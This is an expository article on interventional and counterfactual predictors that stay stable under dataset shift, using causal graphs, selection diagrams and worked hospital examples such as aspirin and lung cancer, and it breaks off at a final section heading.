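# Interventional and counterfactual predictors when no stable conditional distribution exists

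## Shifting mechanisms, causal graphs and stable predictions

A predictive model estimates an unknown quantity, the target, from recorded quantities, the features. Developers usually train such a model on data from one environment, such as a single hospital or year, and then use it in others. Dataset shift is any difference in distribution between the training data and the data in use, and it can make an accurate model inaccurate. Interventional and counterfactual predictors are two kinds of model that resist dataset shift. Both start from a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what, and a judgement about which of those influences may differ in other environments.

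Much of the work on shifting mechanisms uses medical examples, because hospital records mix facts about patients with the habits of the staff. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined the records of 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals over one year. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, whether a test was ordered was associated with the patient's survival, regardless of the result. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the orders predicted three-year survival better than the results did. A doctor who orders a blood test in the middle of the night is presumably worried, so the hour of the order can improve a model's predictions. But the hour also depends on local policy and staffing, which may differ at another hospital.

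In *I-SPEC*, Subbaswamy and Saria (2020) measured how a shift between hospitals affects a mortality model. They took intensive care records of 24,787 patients from three hospitals and added one simulated variable, the time of day of the laboratory measurements. Death was associated with morning measurements at the first hospital, with neither morning nor night at the second, and with night measurements at the third. They trained the model on all the features at the first hospital and scored it by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived (0.5 is guessing). The median score was 0.88 at the first hospital, 0.86 at the second and 0.80 at the third. The decline was modest, probably because the real physiological measurements were still quite informative, but a test on held-out patients from the first hospital would not have revealed it.

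Comparing the two sets of data does not always show how to repair such a model, because different causes can produce the same difference between them. Telling the causes apart requires a description of how the data were generated. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives a fictional example in which a sepsis model performs badly at a second hospital, where the inputs have a different distribution. Investigators try importance weighting, which gives more weight to the training patients who resemble the new ones, but it hardly helps. The second hospital uses different monitors, which produce different numbers for the same patient, so the right repair is to calibrate the measurements.

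### Mechanisms and graphs

The usual form for such a description is the structural causal model. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, build it from a set of recorded variables V₁, …, Vₙ, a set of background variables U that stand for everything outside the model, a probability distribution over U, and one function for each recorded variable:

Vᵢ = fᵢ(parents of Vᵢ, Uᵢ)

The parents of a variable are its direct causes. Under the equation for Vᵢ, changing a parent changes Vᵢ, but forcing a change on Vᵢ does not affect its parents. Drawing an arrow from every parent to its child gives a directed graph, and the methods here require that no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. The strong assumptions are in the missing arrows. If there is no arrow from A to B, the modeler claims that changing A would not change B as long as B's parents and background variables stayed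 fixed. The modeler does not need to know the functions, and usually doesn't know them.

Each function, together with the randomness in its background variable, yields a conditional distribution P(Vᵢ | parents of Vᵢ). This is the mechanism of Vᵢ. If the background variables are independent of one another, the joint distribution is the product of the mechanisms:

P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(Vᵢ | parents of Vᵢ)

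This factorization can make transfer possible because two hospitals with very different joint distributions may differ in only one factor. Everything learned from the training data about the other factors then still holds.

A chest X-ray example makes this concrete. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2022), in *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms*, discuss a pneumonia detector that was accurate at the medical center where its developers trained it and worse at similar centers. It had learned to use the style of the image (inlaid text, orientation, coloring), which depends on equipment and on technicians' preferences. Write Y for pneumonia, X for the style, R for the X-ray image and D for the hospital department. The department influences the style and, in this simplified graph, the chance of pneumonia. Both the style and the disease shape the image.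 So the arrows are D → Y, D → X, X → R and Y → R, and

P(D, Y, X, R) = P(D) P(Y | D) P(X | D) P(R | X, Y)

A center with different protocols has a different P(X | D), but how pneumonia appears in an image of a given style, P(R | X, Y), stays the same.

Now suppose the data do not record the department. D is then a hidden confounder, an unrecorded common cause of two recorded variables. Modelers often leave such a variable out of the graph and join its two effects by a two-headed edge, X ↔ Y. The edge means only that X and Y share some common cause, which may be unknown. The distribution of the recorded variables is the same product as before, summed over the values of D.

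### Reading independence off the graph

A graph also determines which variables can carry information about which others. The rule for working this out is d-separation, which checks each path between two variables, where a path may follow arrows in either direction. Three small patterns are enough to define the whole rule.

In a chain, A → B → C, A and C are dependent, but they become independent once B is known. The same is true of a fork, A ← B → C. For example, pneumonia and image style are associated across a whole hospital because both depend on the department, but they are not associated within one department. In a collider, A → B ← C, A and C are independent at first and become dependent once B is known.

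Collider behavior surprises most people, and Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate it with two coins. Two fair coins tossed separately give independent results. If a witness then truthfully reports that at least one came up tails, three equally likely outcomes remain, so the chance that the first coin shows tails is 2/3. That chance rises to 1 if the second coin is heads and falls to 1/2 if it is tails. The coins do not influence each other, but knowing a common effect of both makes their results dependent. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

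A set of variables Z blocks a longer path if Z contains the middle variable of a chain or fork on the path, or if the path contains a collider and Z contains neither that collider nor any of its descendants. If Z blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given Z in every distribution that the graph permits. The definition includes descendants because conditioning on even a noisy effect of a collider opens the path a little. A two-headed edge counts as a fork whose middle variable is unobserved and so cannot be conditioned on.

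### Setting a value instead of observing it

Conditioning on X = x picks out the cases in which X happened to be x. The notation do(X = x) stands for something else, the distribution that would hold if someone set X to x for everybody, as in a randomized experiment. In the graph, do(X) cuts all the arrows into X. In the factorization it deletes the mechanism of X and puts the constant x wherever X appears in the remaining factors. For the X-ray example this gives

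P(Y, R | do(X = x)) = Σ_D P(D) P(Y | D) P(R | x, Y)

The factor P(X | D), which held the department's protocols, has gone.

In a hypothetical hospital, half the patients are in intensive care, where 40% have pneumonia, and half are outpatients, 10% of whom have it. The hospital uses a portable scanner for 90% of intensive care patients and 10% of outpatients. The pneumonia rate among patients with portable scans is 37%, because most of them come from intensive care. But P(pneumonia | do(portable)) is 25%, the rate among all patients, because the choice of scanner does not affect whether a patient has pneumonia. If a second hospital has the same mix of patients but uses portable scanners for 10% of intensive care patients and 90% of outpatients, the rate among patients with portable scans falls to 13%, while P(pneumonia | do(portable)) is still 25%.

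An interventional distribution can be used for prediction without carrying out the intervention. In the formula above, the unrecorded D appears only in a sum that reduces to P(Y), which can be estimated from the training data. Hidden confounders do not always cancel in this way. The rules of the do-calculus determine when an interventional distribution can be computed from the recorded data.

### Selection diagrams and stability

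The graph still has to show what may change. Pearl and Bareinboim (2011), in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, introduced the selection diagram for this purpose. It is a causal graph with extra nodes, the selection variables S, drawn as squares. An arrow S → V means that the mechanism of V may differ between environments, either in its function or in the distribution of its background variable. Switching environments amounts to conditioning on a different value of S. These values are only labels, and as Butler and colleagues point out, they need no probability distribution.

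*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) calls a variable mutable if a selection variable (S) points to it, and lets its mechanism change arbitrarily and by any amount. The modeler assumes that every variable without an S has the same mechanism in all environments. Any transfer depends on this assumption, because if every variable had an S, the modeler could learn nothing about the next environment from the source.

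The name is unfortunate, because statisticians also use "selection" to mean that a sample leaves out part of a population. In diagrams of that problem, arrows point into S from the variables that decide who enters the sample. Both meanings appear in this literature, since *Counterfactual Normalization* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2018) uses S for selection into the training data.

Data alone cannot show where the selection variables belong, so the analyst has to know or assume it. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine applying the results of a treatment trial in Los Angeles to New York, where language skills have a different distribution. New Yorkers may differ in age, which influences both language skill and the response to treatment, or they may be similar in age but learn language earlier, which has no bearing on the treatment. If neither study recorded age, the same data fit both explanations. The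 average effect carries over unchanged under the second explanation but may not under the first.

A distribution P(Y | Z) is stable if it is the same function of Z in every environment that the diagram allows. The graphical test is whether Z d-separates Y from every selection variable. In the X-ray example, S points at the style X. A model that uses both style and image conditions on X, which is a collider on the path S → X ← D → Y. Conditioning on X opens the path, so P(Y | X, R) is unstable. If the data recorded the department, adding D to the features would block the path at the fork, and P(Y | X, R, D) would be stable. The definition also covers interventional distributions. The intervention do(X) removes the arrow from S into X, which is why the 25% figure was the same in both invented hospitals.

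That same figure doesn't match the pneumonia rate among portable scans at either hospital, where the true values were 37% and 13%. A stable predictor is the same function everywhere but not necessarily accurate everywhere, so a model that ignores the patient and always returns 25% is also stable.

A correct function does not guarantee a constant error rate either. Suppose that in every hospital the risk of disease is 50% for patients with a certain feature and 1% for those without it. If a tenth of the patients have the feature, the best possible yes-or-no predictions are wrong about 6% of the time; if nine tenths have it, they are wrong about 45% of the time. In their 2018 paper, Subbaswamy and Saria applied the word "stable" to a model's performance, whereas later definitions concern the distribution that the model represents. In this example, performance changes although that distribution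 stays the same. Any guarantee also covers only the shifts marked in the causal graph, so a stable predictor can fail like any other if a mechanism without a selection variable changes.

### Methods with and without data from the new environment

Most older methods for handling dataset shift are reactive. They use data from the new environment, often without labels, to reweight the training cases or to find features that behave similarly in both environments. This is sensible when such data is available, but a developer may not know where a model will be used, or may be selling it to many hospitals at once. Proactive methods prepare the model for shifts in advance, without data from the new environment.

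Methods for prediction under distribution shift differ in what they require. Some assume that the new distribution lies within some distance of the old one and train for the worst case inside that range, with no guarantee beyond it. Others compare datasets from several source environments and keep whatever relation is the same in all of them. This takes no expert knowledge, but it leaves the developer unsure which shifts the model is protected against. If the training hospitals used different X-ray equipment but the same protocols, the model may well fail at a hospital with other protocols. Graph-based methods require the modeler to supply the causal graph and specify which mechanisms may shift. If the graph is correct, they guarantee stability under those shifts, however large, but not under others.

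The graph-based work began in 2011 with a different problem, when Pearl and Bareinboim studied how to apply experimental results from one population to another, usually with the help of new observations from the second. They also considered purely predictive relations, and they defined "direct transportability" as the case in which a relation holds in the new population without adjustment. Stability is the predictive version of that case. In 2018, Subbaswamy and Saria turned to prediction without data from the new population. Their counterfactual normalization drops features that depend on the target variable through shifting mechanisms, then recovers some of the lost information with adjusted features, such as the blood pressure a patient would have had without treatment. The method relied on additive mechanisms, in which each cause contributes separately. In 2019, Subbaswamy and colleagues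 removed that requirement with graph surgery, which predicts from an interventional distribution and can also handle changes in the mechanism of the target variable itself. Their example was hospitals that differ in which patients they give aspirin. *I-SPEC* followed in 2020 and relaxed the need for a complete graph by learning part of it from data. The 2022 paper by Subbaswamy and colleagues arranged conditional, interventional and counterfactual predictors in a three-level hierarchy, according to how precisely each can remove a shifting influence while keeping the rest.

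## When no conditional distribution is stable

The simplest stable predictor is an ordinary model trained on a well-chosen subset of the features, an approach Subbaswamy and colleagues named graph pruning in 2019. It works if some set Z of recorded features d-separates the target Y from every selection variable S. Z can be empty, in which case the model predicts the base rate, P(Y), for every patient. Pruning fails if no stable set exists, and it is of little use if every stable set leaves out nearly all the predictive information.

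### Testing for a stable feature set

A modeler who has the graph does not need to try all 2ⁿ subsets of n features. *Algorithmics for Graphical Separation Criteria* (Chavira-Flores, Weichwald and Henckel, 2026) gives R and Python code that checks a d-separation statement in time proportional to the size of the graph. *Separators and Adjustment Sets in Causal Graphs* (van der Zander, Liśkiewicz and Textor, 2018) gives efficient algorithms for finding a separating set, which allow for hidden confounders and let the modeler require some variables and exclude others.

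Selection variables have no causes of their own, so it is enough to check one set of features, all the recorded ancestors of Y (its direct and indirect causes). This set is stable if it separates Y from every S, and if it doesn't, no other set of recorded features will separate them.

A modeler can also check whether any stable set contains a particular feature. The set to test consists of that feature, its recorded ancestors and the recorded ancestors of Y, excluding Y itself. Judging each feature on its own would be a mistake, because conditioning on one variable can undo or repair the effect of conditioning on another. In an example from van der Zander and colleagues, family income affects both a person's education and their mother's diabetes, while the mother's genetic risk affects both her own diabetes and the person's. Conditioning on the mother's diabetes blocks one path between the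 person's education and diabetes but opens another, through income and genetic risk. Conditioning on the genetic risk as well blocks the second path.

A set that fails the graphical test may still give the same predictions in two particular hospitals, for instance because two changes happen to cancel, but this is not guaranteed.

### Aspirin, smoking and chest pain

In the main example of the 2019 paper, a model has to diagnose lung cancer (Y) from whether the patient takes aspirin (A) and whether the patient has chest pain (C). Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking (K), which is not in the data, raises the risk of lung cancer. It also raises the risk of heart disease, so doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers. The arrows are K → Y, K → A, Y → C and A → C. Prescribing policy differs between hospitals, so S points at A.

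One path from S to the target, S → A ← K → Y, is blocked because aspirin (A) is a collider on it. Conditioning on A opens the path, and so does conditioning on chest pain (C), because chest pain is an effect of aspirin. Conditioning on C also opens a second path, S → A → C ← Y. The empty set is therefore the only stable feature set.

Some invented numbers show the size of the problem. Half of the patients smoke. Lung cancer affects 0.4 of smokers and 0.1 of nonsmokers (far too many, but it keeps the arithmetic easy). At the source hospital, 0.8 of smokers and 0.2 of nonsmokers take aspirin. At a second hospital these two figures are swapped. The probability of chest pain is the same at both:

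| | No aspirin | Aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| No cancer | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Consider a patient at the source hospital who takes aspirin and has chest pain. The calculation begins with what aspirin reveals about smoking:

P(K=1 | A=1) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The chance of cancer given aspirin is an average over smokers and nonsmokers:

P(Y=1 | A=1) = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34

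Bayes' rule then brings in the chest pain:

P(Y=1 | A=1, C=1) = (0.34 × 0.6) / (0.34 × 0.6 + 0.66 × 0.1) = 0.204 / 0.270 = 0.756

At the second hospital, aspirin points the other way, towards not smoking:

P(K=1 | A=1) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

P(Y=1 | A=1) = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16

P(Y=1 | A=1, C=1) = (0.16 × 0.6) / (0.16 × 0.6 + 0.84 × 0.1) = 0.096 / 0.180 = 0.533

The base rate is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 at both hospitals, since aspirin does not affect who has cancer. The same steps give the probability of cancer for the other patients:

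| Patient | Source hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirin, chest pain | 0.756 | 0.533 |
| No aspirin, chest pain | 0.364 | 0.607 |
| Aspirin, no chest pain | 0.186 | 0.078 |
| No aspirin, no chest pain | 0.026 | 0.069 |

Among patients with chest pain, those on aspirin have a higher risk of cancer than those not on it at the source hospital, but a lower risk at the second. If the source model diagnoses cancer whenever its estimate exceeds 0.5, it misdiagnoses 18.1% of patients at the source hospital and 24.4% at the second, where always predicting "no cancer" would misdiagnose 25%.

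Removing the variable with the shifting mechanism, aspirin, does not solve the problem, because P(Y=1 | C=1) also changes, from 0.523 to 0.588. How often cancer and chest pain occur together depends on who takes aspirin, even if the model leaves aspirin out.

The base rate is stable, but it can also be inaccurate. *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* (Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues, 2017) splits a model's error in a new environment into transfer bias, which arises because the relation the model learned has changed, and incomplete information bias, which arises because the model leaves features out. For the patient with aspirin and chest pain at the second hospital, the source model has a transfer bias of 0.22 (0.756 against 0.533), while the base rate has an incomplete information bias of 0.28 (0.25 against 0.533), so the unstable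 source model is more accurate. If the second hospital instead gave aspirin to all nonsmokers and no smokers, the true probability would be 0.4. The source model would then be off by 0.36 and the base rate by only 0.15. A developer who doesn't know the next hospital's policy can't tell which case to expect.

### More data, and better data

The source model's estimate of 0.756 is not a mistake about the source hospital. The conditional distribution has this form, up to a constant that makes the probabilities add to one:

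P(Y | A, C) ∝ P(C | Y, A) Σ_K P(Y | K) P(K | A)

The last factor, P(K | A), contains the prescribing policy. With more patients from the source hospital, any sufficiently flexible model will get closer to 0.756, and a more flexible model will reproduce the local policy more faithfully. Magliacane and colleagues point out that transfer bias can be arbitrarily large even with infinite training data. Pooling data from many hospitals replaces one policy with an average of several, which need not resemble the policy at the next hospital.

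Recording smoking does help, just as recording the hospital department did in the X-ray example, because conditioning on K blocks the path S → A ← K → Y. The prediction becomes

P(Y | K, A, C) ∝ P(Y | K) P(C | Y, A)

and the policy has dropped out. For patients with aspirin and chest pain, the probability of cancer is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8 for smokers and 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.4 for nonsmokers, at both hospitals. The unstable figures were mixtures of these two. Smokers make up eight ninths of such patients at the source hospital, which gives 0.756, and one third at the second, which gives 0.533.

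The model now has to keep aspirin, because a variable whose mechanism shifts can still be needed to interpret the other features. If the model uses smoking and chest pain without aspirin, the path S → A → C ← Y is open again, and the probability of cancer for a smoker with chest pain falls from 0.759 at the source hospital to 0.683 at the second.

### When even the base rate shifts

The front-door graph, which Subbaswamy and colleagues discuss in the supplement to their 2019 paper, lacks even the stable base rate that the aspirin graph has. Its arrows are M → Z → Y, a hidden confounder affects both M and Y, and S points at M. For example, let M be a prescription for a drug, Z a high level of the drug in the blood, and Y kidney damage. The drug harms the kidneys only through its level in the blood. Frailty, which nobody records, affects both the doctor's decision and the kidneys. Hospitals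 differ in how readily they prescribe the drug to frail patients.

Every choice of features leaves some path from S to Y open. A model that uses no features leaves S → M → Z → Y open, and a hospital that prescribes differently has a different amount of kidney damage. Conditioning on Z blocks this path but opens S → M ↔ Y, because M is a collider on that path and Z is an effect of M. Conditioning on M also opens S → M ↔ Y.

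Again some invented numbers show the effect. Half of the patients are frail, and the source hospital prescribes the drug to 0.8 of frail patients and 0.2 of the others, while the second hospital does the reverse. A high blood level occurs in 0.9 of patients with a prescription and 0.1 of those without. With a high level, the risk of kidney damage is 0.6 for frail patients and 0.2 for others; without it, 0.3 and 0.1. The probability of kidney damage then changes whatever the model uses:

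| What the model knows | Source hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.324 | 0.276 |
| Prescription | 0.494 | 0.266 |
| High blood level | 0.496 | 0.304 |
| Prescription and high blood level | 0.520 | 0.280 |

The third row uses the blood level, the only recorded direct cause of kidney damage. A common rule of thumb is that a target's direct causes predict it in the same way everywhere. The rule fails here because the blood level also carries information about frailty, through the doctor's decision. Recording frailty would again solve the problem, since frailty and the blood level together separate Y from S.

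### When the target's own mechanism shifts

Under target shift, S points directly at Y, so conditioning on other variables cannot block its effect. This is common in medicine. The best-known version is label shift, in which the prevalence of a disease varies but the disease produces the same symptoms everywhere. By Bayes' rule, the probability of disease given the symptoms then changes with the prevalence.

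Recording more causes of the target does not solve the problem. Suppose the two hospitals in the aspirin example have the same prescribing policy, but smokers and nonsmokers at the second each have half the cancer risk of those at the first, perhaps because they are younger. The base rate falls from 0.25 to 0.125. Even with smoking recorded, the probability of cancer for a smoker with aspirin and chest pain falls from 0.8 to 0.6, because P(Y | K) now differs between the hospitals. P(C | Y, A), which describes how chest pain arises from cancer and aspirin, remains stable. It provides information about the target, but any conditional distribution of Y that uses it also depends on the shifted risk.

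Target shift and the front-door graph fail for the same formal reason, an inducing path. *Finding Invariant Predictors Efficiently via Causal Structure* (Lee, Rahman and Kocaoglu, 2023) defines this as a path on which every variable between the endpoints is a collider and an ancestor of one of the endpoints. (Hidden confounders appear here only as two-headed edges.) Conditioning on such a collider opens the path there. Leaving it out does not help. The collider is a cause of an endpoint, so its influence reaches that endpoint by another route unless the model conditions on a variable along that route. That variable is a descendant of the collider, so conditioning on it opens the collider anyway. According to *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (2013), two variables stay dependent given every set of recorded variables if and only if an inducing path joins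 them.

In the front-door graph, S → M ↔ Y is an inducing path, because M is a collider and a cause of Y. Under target shift, S → Y is an inducing path because it has no intermediate variables. In the aspirin graph, S → A ↔ Y is not an inducing path, because aspirin does not cause cancer, so the empty set is stable. The same idea explains why it is enough to check one candidate, the set of all recorded ancestors of Y, to determine whether a stable set exists. If a path stays open after conditioning on this set, every variable along it must be a collider and an ancestor of Y, because any non-collider would also be an ancestor of Y, so it would be in the set and block the path.

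### What feature-selection methods assume

Several methods look for a stable feature set without a graph. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) use labeled data from several training environments. They fit a regression for each subset of features and test whether its errors have the same distribution in every environment. They then choose the passing subset that predicts best on held-out data.

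The method assumes that some subset predicts the target in the same way in all the training environments, and that this also holds in the new one. The training data can test only the first assumption. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge this and believe that nothing substantial can be said about an unseen environment without some assumption of the second kind. They justify both assumptions by noting that the direct causes of the target form such a subset as long as nothing intervenes on the target. But their causal model has independent noise terms, which rules out hidden confounders, and the kidney example shows what can happen when there is one.

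If no subset passes, their method falls back on the average of the target or, in one experiment, on the subset that came closest to passing. The average is stable in the aspirin example, but it changes in the front-door graph and under target shift, so there the fallback has the instability that the method was meant to avoid.

The method also does not protect against shifts absent from the training data. In simulations by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, it usually kept features that had not shifted during training, which makes sense for accuracy. But if all the training hospitals prescribed aspirin by the same policy, it would accept aspirin and chest pain together.

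Magliacane and colleagues allow for hidden confounders and use data from the new environment that include every variable except the target. Their method uses patterns of independence in the data to determine whether a set of features must separate the target from a "context" variable, which plays the part of S. If it cannot establish this for any set, it makes no prediction. It made a prediction in 121 of 200 simulated three-variable systems. Some of the other 79 may have a stable set, because the method also abstains when the data are inconclusive.

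Abstaining is a sensible response to the front-door graph. Target shift, however, violates the method's assumption that the context has no direct effect on the target, so the method may accept a set of features that is not stable. Magliacane and colleagues call this assumption strong, but defend it for cases such as gene knockouts, where disabling one gene directly affects only that gene's own expression and the target is the expression of another gene. The assumption is much harder to defend in a hospital, where the risk of disease often varies with the local population.

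Both methods are also limited, independently of their assumptions, because they search only among conditional distributions. In a graph from the 2022 paper by Subbaswamy and colleagues, the target Y influences a feature X through a shifting mechanism, and both influence another feature, Z. Conditioning on either X or Z makes a model depend on the shifting mechanism, so a stable conditional distribution can use only a third feature, V, even though the mechanism that produces Z is the same everywhere. An interventional distribution can use the information in that stable mechanism, and can sometimes be stable where no conditional distribution is, including in the front-door graph and under target shift. However, Lee and colleagues give a graph in which one additional hidden confounder rules out every stable interventional predictor as well.

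## Building a graph surgery predictor

In the aspirin example, knowing that a patient takes aspirin helps diagnosis in two ways. It makes chest pain stronger evidence of cancer, which is true in every hospital. It is also a clue to whether the patient smokes, but that link depends on local prescribing. Graph surgery keeps aspirin's effect on pain and removes its link to smoking.

The method predicts Y as if someone had intervened to set each mutable variable to its observed value. For a patient on aspirin, the model computes the probability of cancer in a hypothetical hospital where doctors give aspirin without regard to smoking. The method deletes each mutable variable's mechanism from the factorization but keeps the variable's observed value.

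### Why the intervention gives stability

Proposition 1 of the 2019 paper by Subbaswamy and colleagues guarantees that P(W | do(X)) is stable for any set X of recorded variables that includes all the mutable ones, and any set W of recorded variables outside X.

The intervention do(X) makes W independent of the selection variables S. It removes every arrow into X. S has arrows only into M, and X includes all of M, so the intervention removes every arrow out of S. No arrows enter S either, so no path connects S to W.

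The factorization leads to the same conclusion, because the intervention deletes the only factors that can differ between environments, however far they have shifted.

A predictor also needs to use the features that have not shifted. Let Z be a set of such features. Then

P(Y | Z, do(M)) = P(Y, Z | do(M)) / P(Z | do(M))

The numerator and denominator are both stable by Proposition 1, so their ratio is stable too. Even though it is stable, hidden confounders sometimes make this distribution impossible to compute from source data. A procedure called the ID algorithm determines when this happens.

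### Surgery on the aspirin graph

With smoking included, the joint distribution in the aspirin example is

P(K, Y, A, C) = P(K) P(Y | K) P(A | K) P(C | Y, A)

Only aspirin is mutable. The intervention do(A) deletes P(A | K), the prescribing policy:

P(K, Y, C | do(A)) = P(K) P(Y | K) P(C | Y, A)

Smoking is not in the data, so the next step is to sum over it. It now appears only in the first two factors, whose sum is the base rate P(Y):

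P(Y, C | do(A)) = P(Y) P(C | Y, A)

Dividing by the total over both values of Y gives the predictor:

P(Y | C, do(A)) ∝ P(Y) P(C | Y, A)

The source hospital's data are enough to estimate both factors, even without a record of smoking. The ordinary conditional distribution is proportional to P(Y | A) P(C | Y, A). Surgery changes only the first factor, replacing the cancer rate among patients with the same aspirin status, P(Y | A), with the rate among all patients, P(Y).

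For a patient with aspirin and chest pain, the calculation is

P(Y=1 | C=1, do(A=1)) = (0.25 × 0.6) / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.150 / 0.225 = 0.667

The second hospital's data would give the same answer, because it has the same base rate and the same P(C | Y, A). The other patients work out similarly:

| Patient | True probability, source hospital | True probability, second hospital | Surgery, both hospitals |
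|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin, chest pain | 0.756 | 0.533 | 0.667 |
| No aspirin, chest pain | 0.364 | 0.607 | 0.500 |
| Aspirin, no chest pain | 0.186 | 0.078 | 0.129 |
| No aspirin, no chest pain | 0.026 | 0.069 | 0.045 |

The surgery estimate differs from the true probability at both hospitals for all four kinds of patient. At the source hospital, a patient on aspirin probably smokes, while at the second hospital that patient probably doesn't. The figure of 0.667 would be correct at a hospital where smokers and nonsmokers were equally likely to get aspirin.

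The Brier score measures how much this worsens the predictions. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for cancer and 0 for no cancer, so a lower score is better.

| Predictor | Source hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional model trained at the source | 0.134 | 0.152 |
| Surgery | 0.140 | 0.134 |
| Base rate, P(Y) | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

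The surgery predictor scores 0.006 worse at the source hospital and 0.019 better at the second. A model trained on the second hospital's records would score 0.128 there, so the surgery predictor is close to the best possible score without training on any of those records. It also does much better than the base rate, which is the only prediction a stable feature set allows in this graph.

Which model predicts better depends on how much prescribing at the next hospital differs from prescribing at the source. Suppose a hospital gives aspirin to a fraction a of smokers and 1 − a of nonsmokers, and a is 0.8 at the source. The conditional model has a better Brier score than the surgery predictor only when a is above about 0.65. A developer who is confident that prescribing varies only a little would do better to keep the conditional model, even though it is unstable.

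### When the target's own mechanism shifts

Under target shift, M includes Y itself. Proposition 1 then requires an intervention on the target, which sounds odd, since the target is the unknown quantity. Once someone has set Y, it has no distribution left to predict. But its effects still do, and the model can ask how probable the observed symptoms would be under each possible value of Y. In the aspirin graph this leaves

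P(C | do(Y, A)) = P(C | Y, A)

Subbaswamy and colleagues turn this into a predictor by rescaling it so that the values for Y = 1 and Y = 0 add to one. For a patient on aspirin with chest pain, the result is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.857. The formula no longer contains the risk of cancer or the prescribing policy, so the predictor is stable under changes in either.

Rescaling in this way also discards the base rate, because it amounts to assuming that half of all patients have cancer, whether or not they take aspirin. The true rate at the source hospital is a quarter, which is why 0.857 is so much higher than the correct value there, 0.756.

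The loss of accuracy can be severe. The table below gives Brier scores at the source hospital, at the hospital from the earlier target-shift example where everyone has half the risk, and at an invented referral clinic where 90% of smokers and 80% of nonsmokers have cancer. Prescribing is the same at all three.

| Predictor | Source hospital | Half the risk | Referral clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional model trained at the source | 0.134 | 0.099 | 0.330 |
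| Surgery, intervening on Y and A | 0.173 | 0.171 | 0.170 |
| Always 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.125 | 0.4875 |

The graph surgery predictor scores about the same everywhere, but at the hospital with half the risk it does worse than a constant guess. It is useful only at the clinic, where the cancer rate built into the conditional model is far too low. Someone who expects prevalence to vary by a factor of two has little reason to use its probabilities.

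The rescaled figure is more useful as an input to a further calculation. A hospital that knows its own cancer rate among aspirin users can use Bayes' rule to put that rate back in. At the hospital with half the risk, the rate is 0.17, so the corrected probability for a patient with aspirin and chest pain is (0.17 × 0.6) / (0.17 × 0.6 + 0.83 × 0.1) = 0.551, which matches the true probability there. However, this correction requires data from the new hospital, and graph surgery was meant to work without such data.

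### An intervention does not guarantee stability

Proposition 1 requires an intervention on all of M. If the intervention leaves out a mutable variable, the resulting distribution can be as unstable as an ordinary conditional one.

Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, prove a result that makes this plain. Concept drift is dataset shift that happens over time, and they classify it by which part of the causal model has changed. In "confounder drift", a common cause C of a feature X and the target y changes its distribution, while every other mechanism stays the same. They show that P(y | do(X), c), the effect of setting X among cases with a known value of C, does not change. But the average over all cases is

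P(y | do(X)) = Σ_c P(y | X, c) P(c)

and this does change, because P(c) is one of its factors.

In the medical example, X is a treatment, y is recovery and C is the severity of the disease. Suppose that treated patients recover 90% of the time if the disease is mild and 50% if it is severe. If half of the patients are severe cases, P(recovery | do(treatment)) is 70%. If the share of severe cases rises to 80%, this probability falls to 58%, although the treatment works as well as before for each patient.

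In the selection diagram, S points at C, and do(X) does not remove that arrow. If severity is in the data, conditioning on it solves the problem. Severity has no causes in this graph, so observing it is equivalent to setting it, and using P(y | do(X), c) is already equivalent to intervening on every variable that Proposition 1 requires.

If severity is not in the data, the model cannot condition on it or intervene on it. The 2019 method therefore removes each hidden variable from the graph before looking for a predictor. It redirects any selection variable that pointed at a hidden variable to the recorded variables that the hidden variable affects. If a hidden confounder of X and y drifts, both are mutable and the problem becomes one of target shift.

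The aspirin graph has the same weakness. The surgery estimate of 0.667 assumes that half of the patients smoke in every hospital. If 80% smoke, the base rate of cancer rises to 0.34 and P(Y=1 | C=1, do(A=1)) rises to 0.756. A modeler who expects smoking rates to differ has to mark both cancer and aspirin as mutable, and is left with the rescaled P(C | Y, A), which lacks the base rate. This is easy to overlook because smoking doesn't appear in the final formula.

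An earlier method assumed that there were no hidden confounders. In *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, Schulam and Saria (2017) studied risk models whose predictions depend on the treatment policy in their training data. They cite a model that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others, because the hospital had been sending them straight to intensive care. Using the model to decide whom to send home might have harmed these patients. Schulam and Saria instead predicted what would happen under a specified course of treatment, such as no treatment. Graph surgery differs slightly because it sets the treatment to the value that the patient actually received, but neither method's predictions depend on the treatment policy in the training data.

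They tested the idea on simulated patients whose health was measured repeatedly over 24 hours. They trained models on data from different treatment policies and compared the risk scores (from 0 to 1) that the models gave the same test patients. An ordinary model's scores differed by 0.083 on average between two policies that met the method's assumptions, while the new model's differed by 0.001. With a third policy that violated the assumptions, the new model's scores changed by 0.128, not much less than the ordinary model's 0.162.

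The central assumption is that the policy used no unrecorded information that also predicts the outcome. Schulam and Saria note that data cannot test this assumption. The aspirin example violates it because doctors know who smokes but the records do not show it. Graph surgery does not require the assumption in general, but it does require a graph that shows where the hidden confounders are.

### Searching for a predictor

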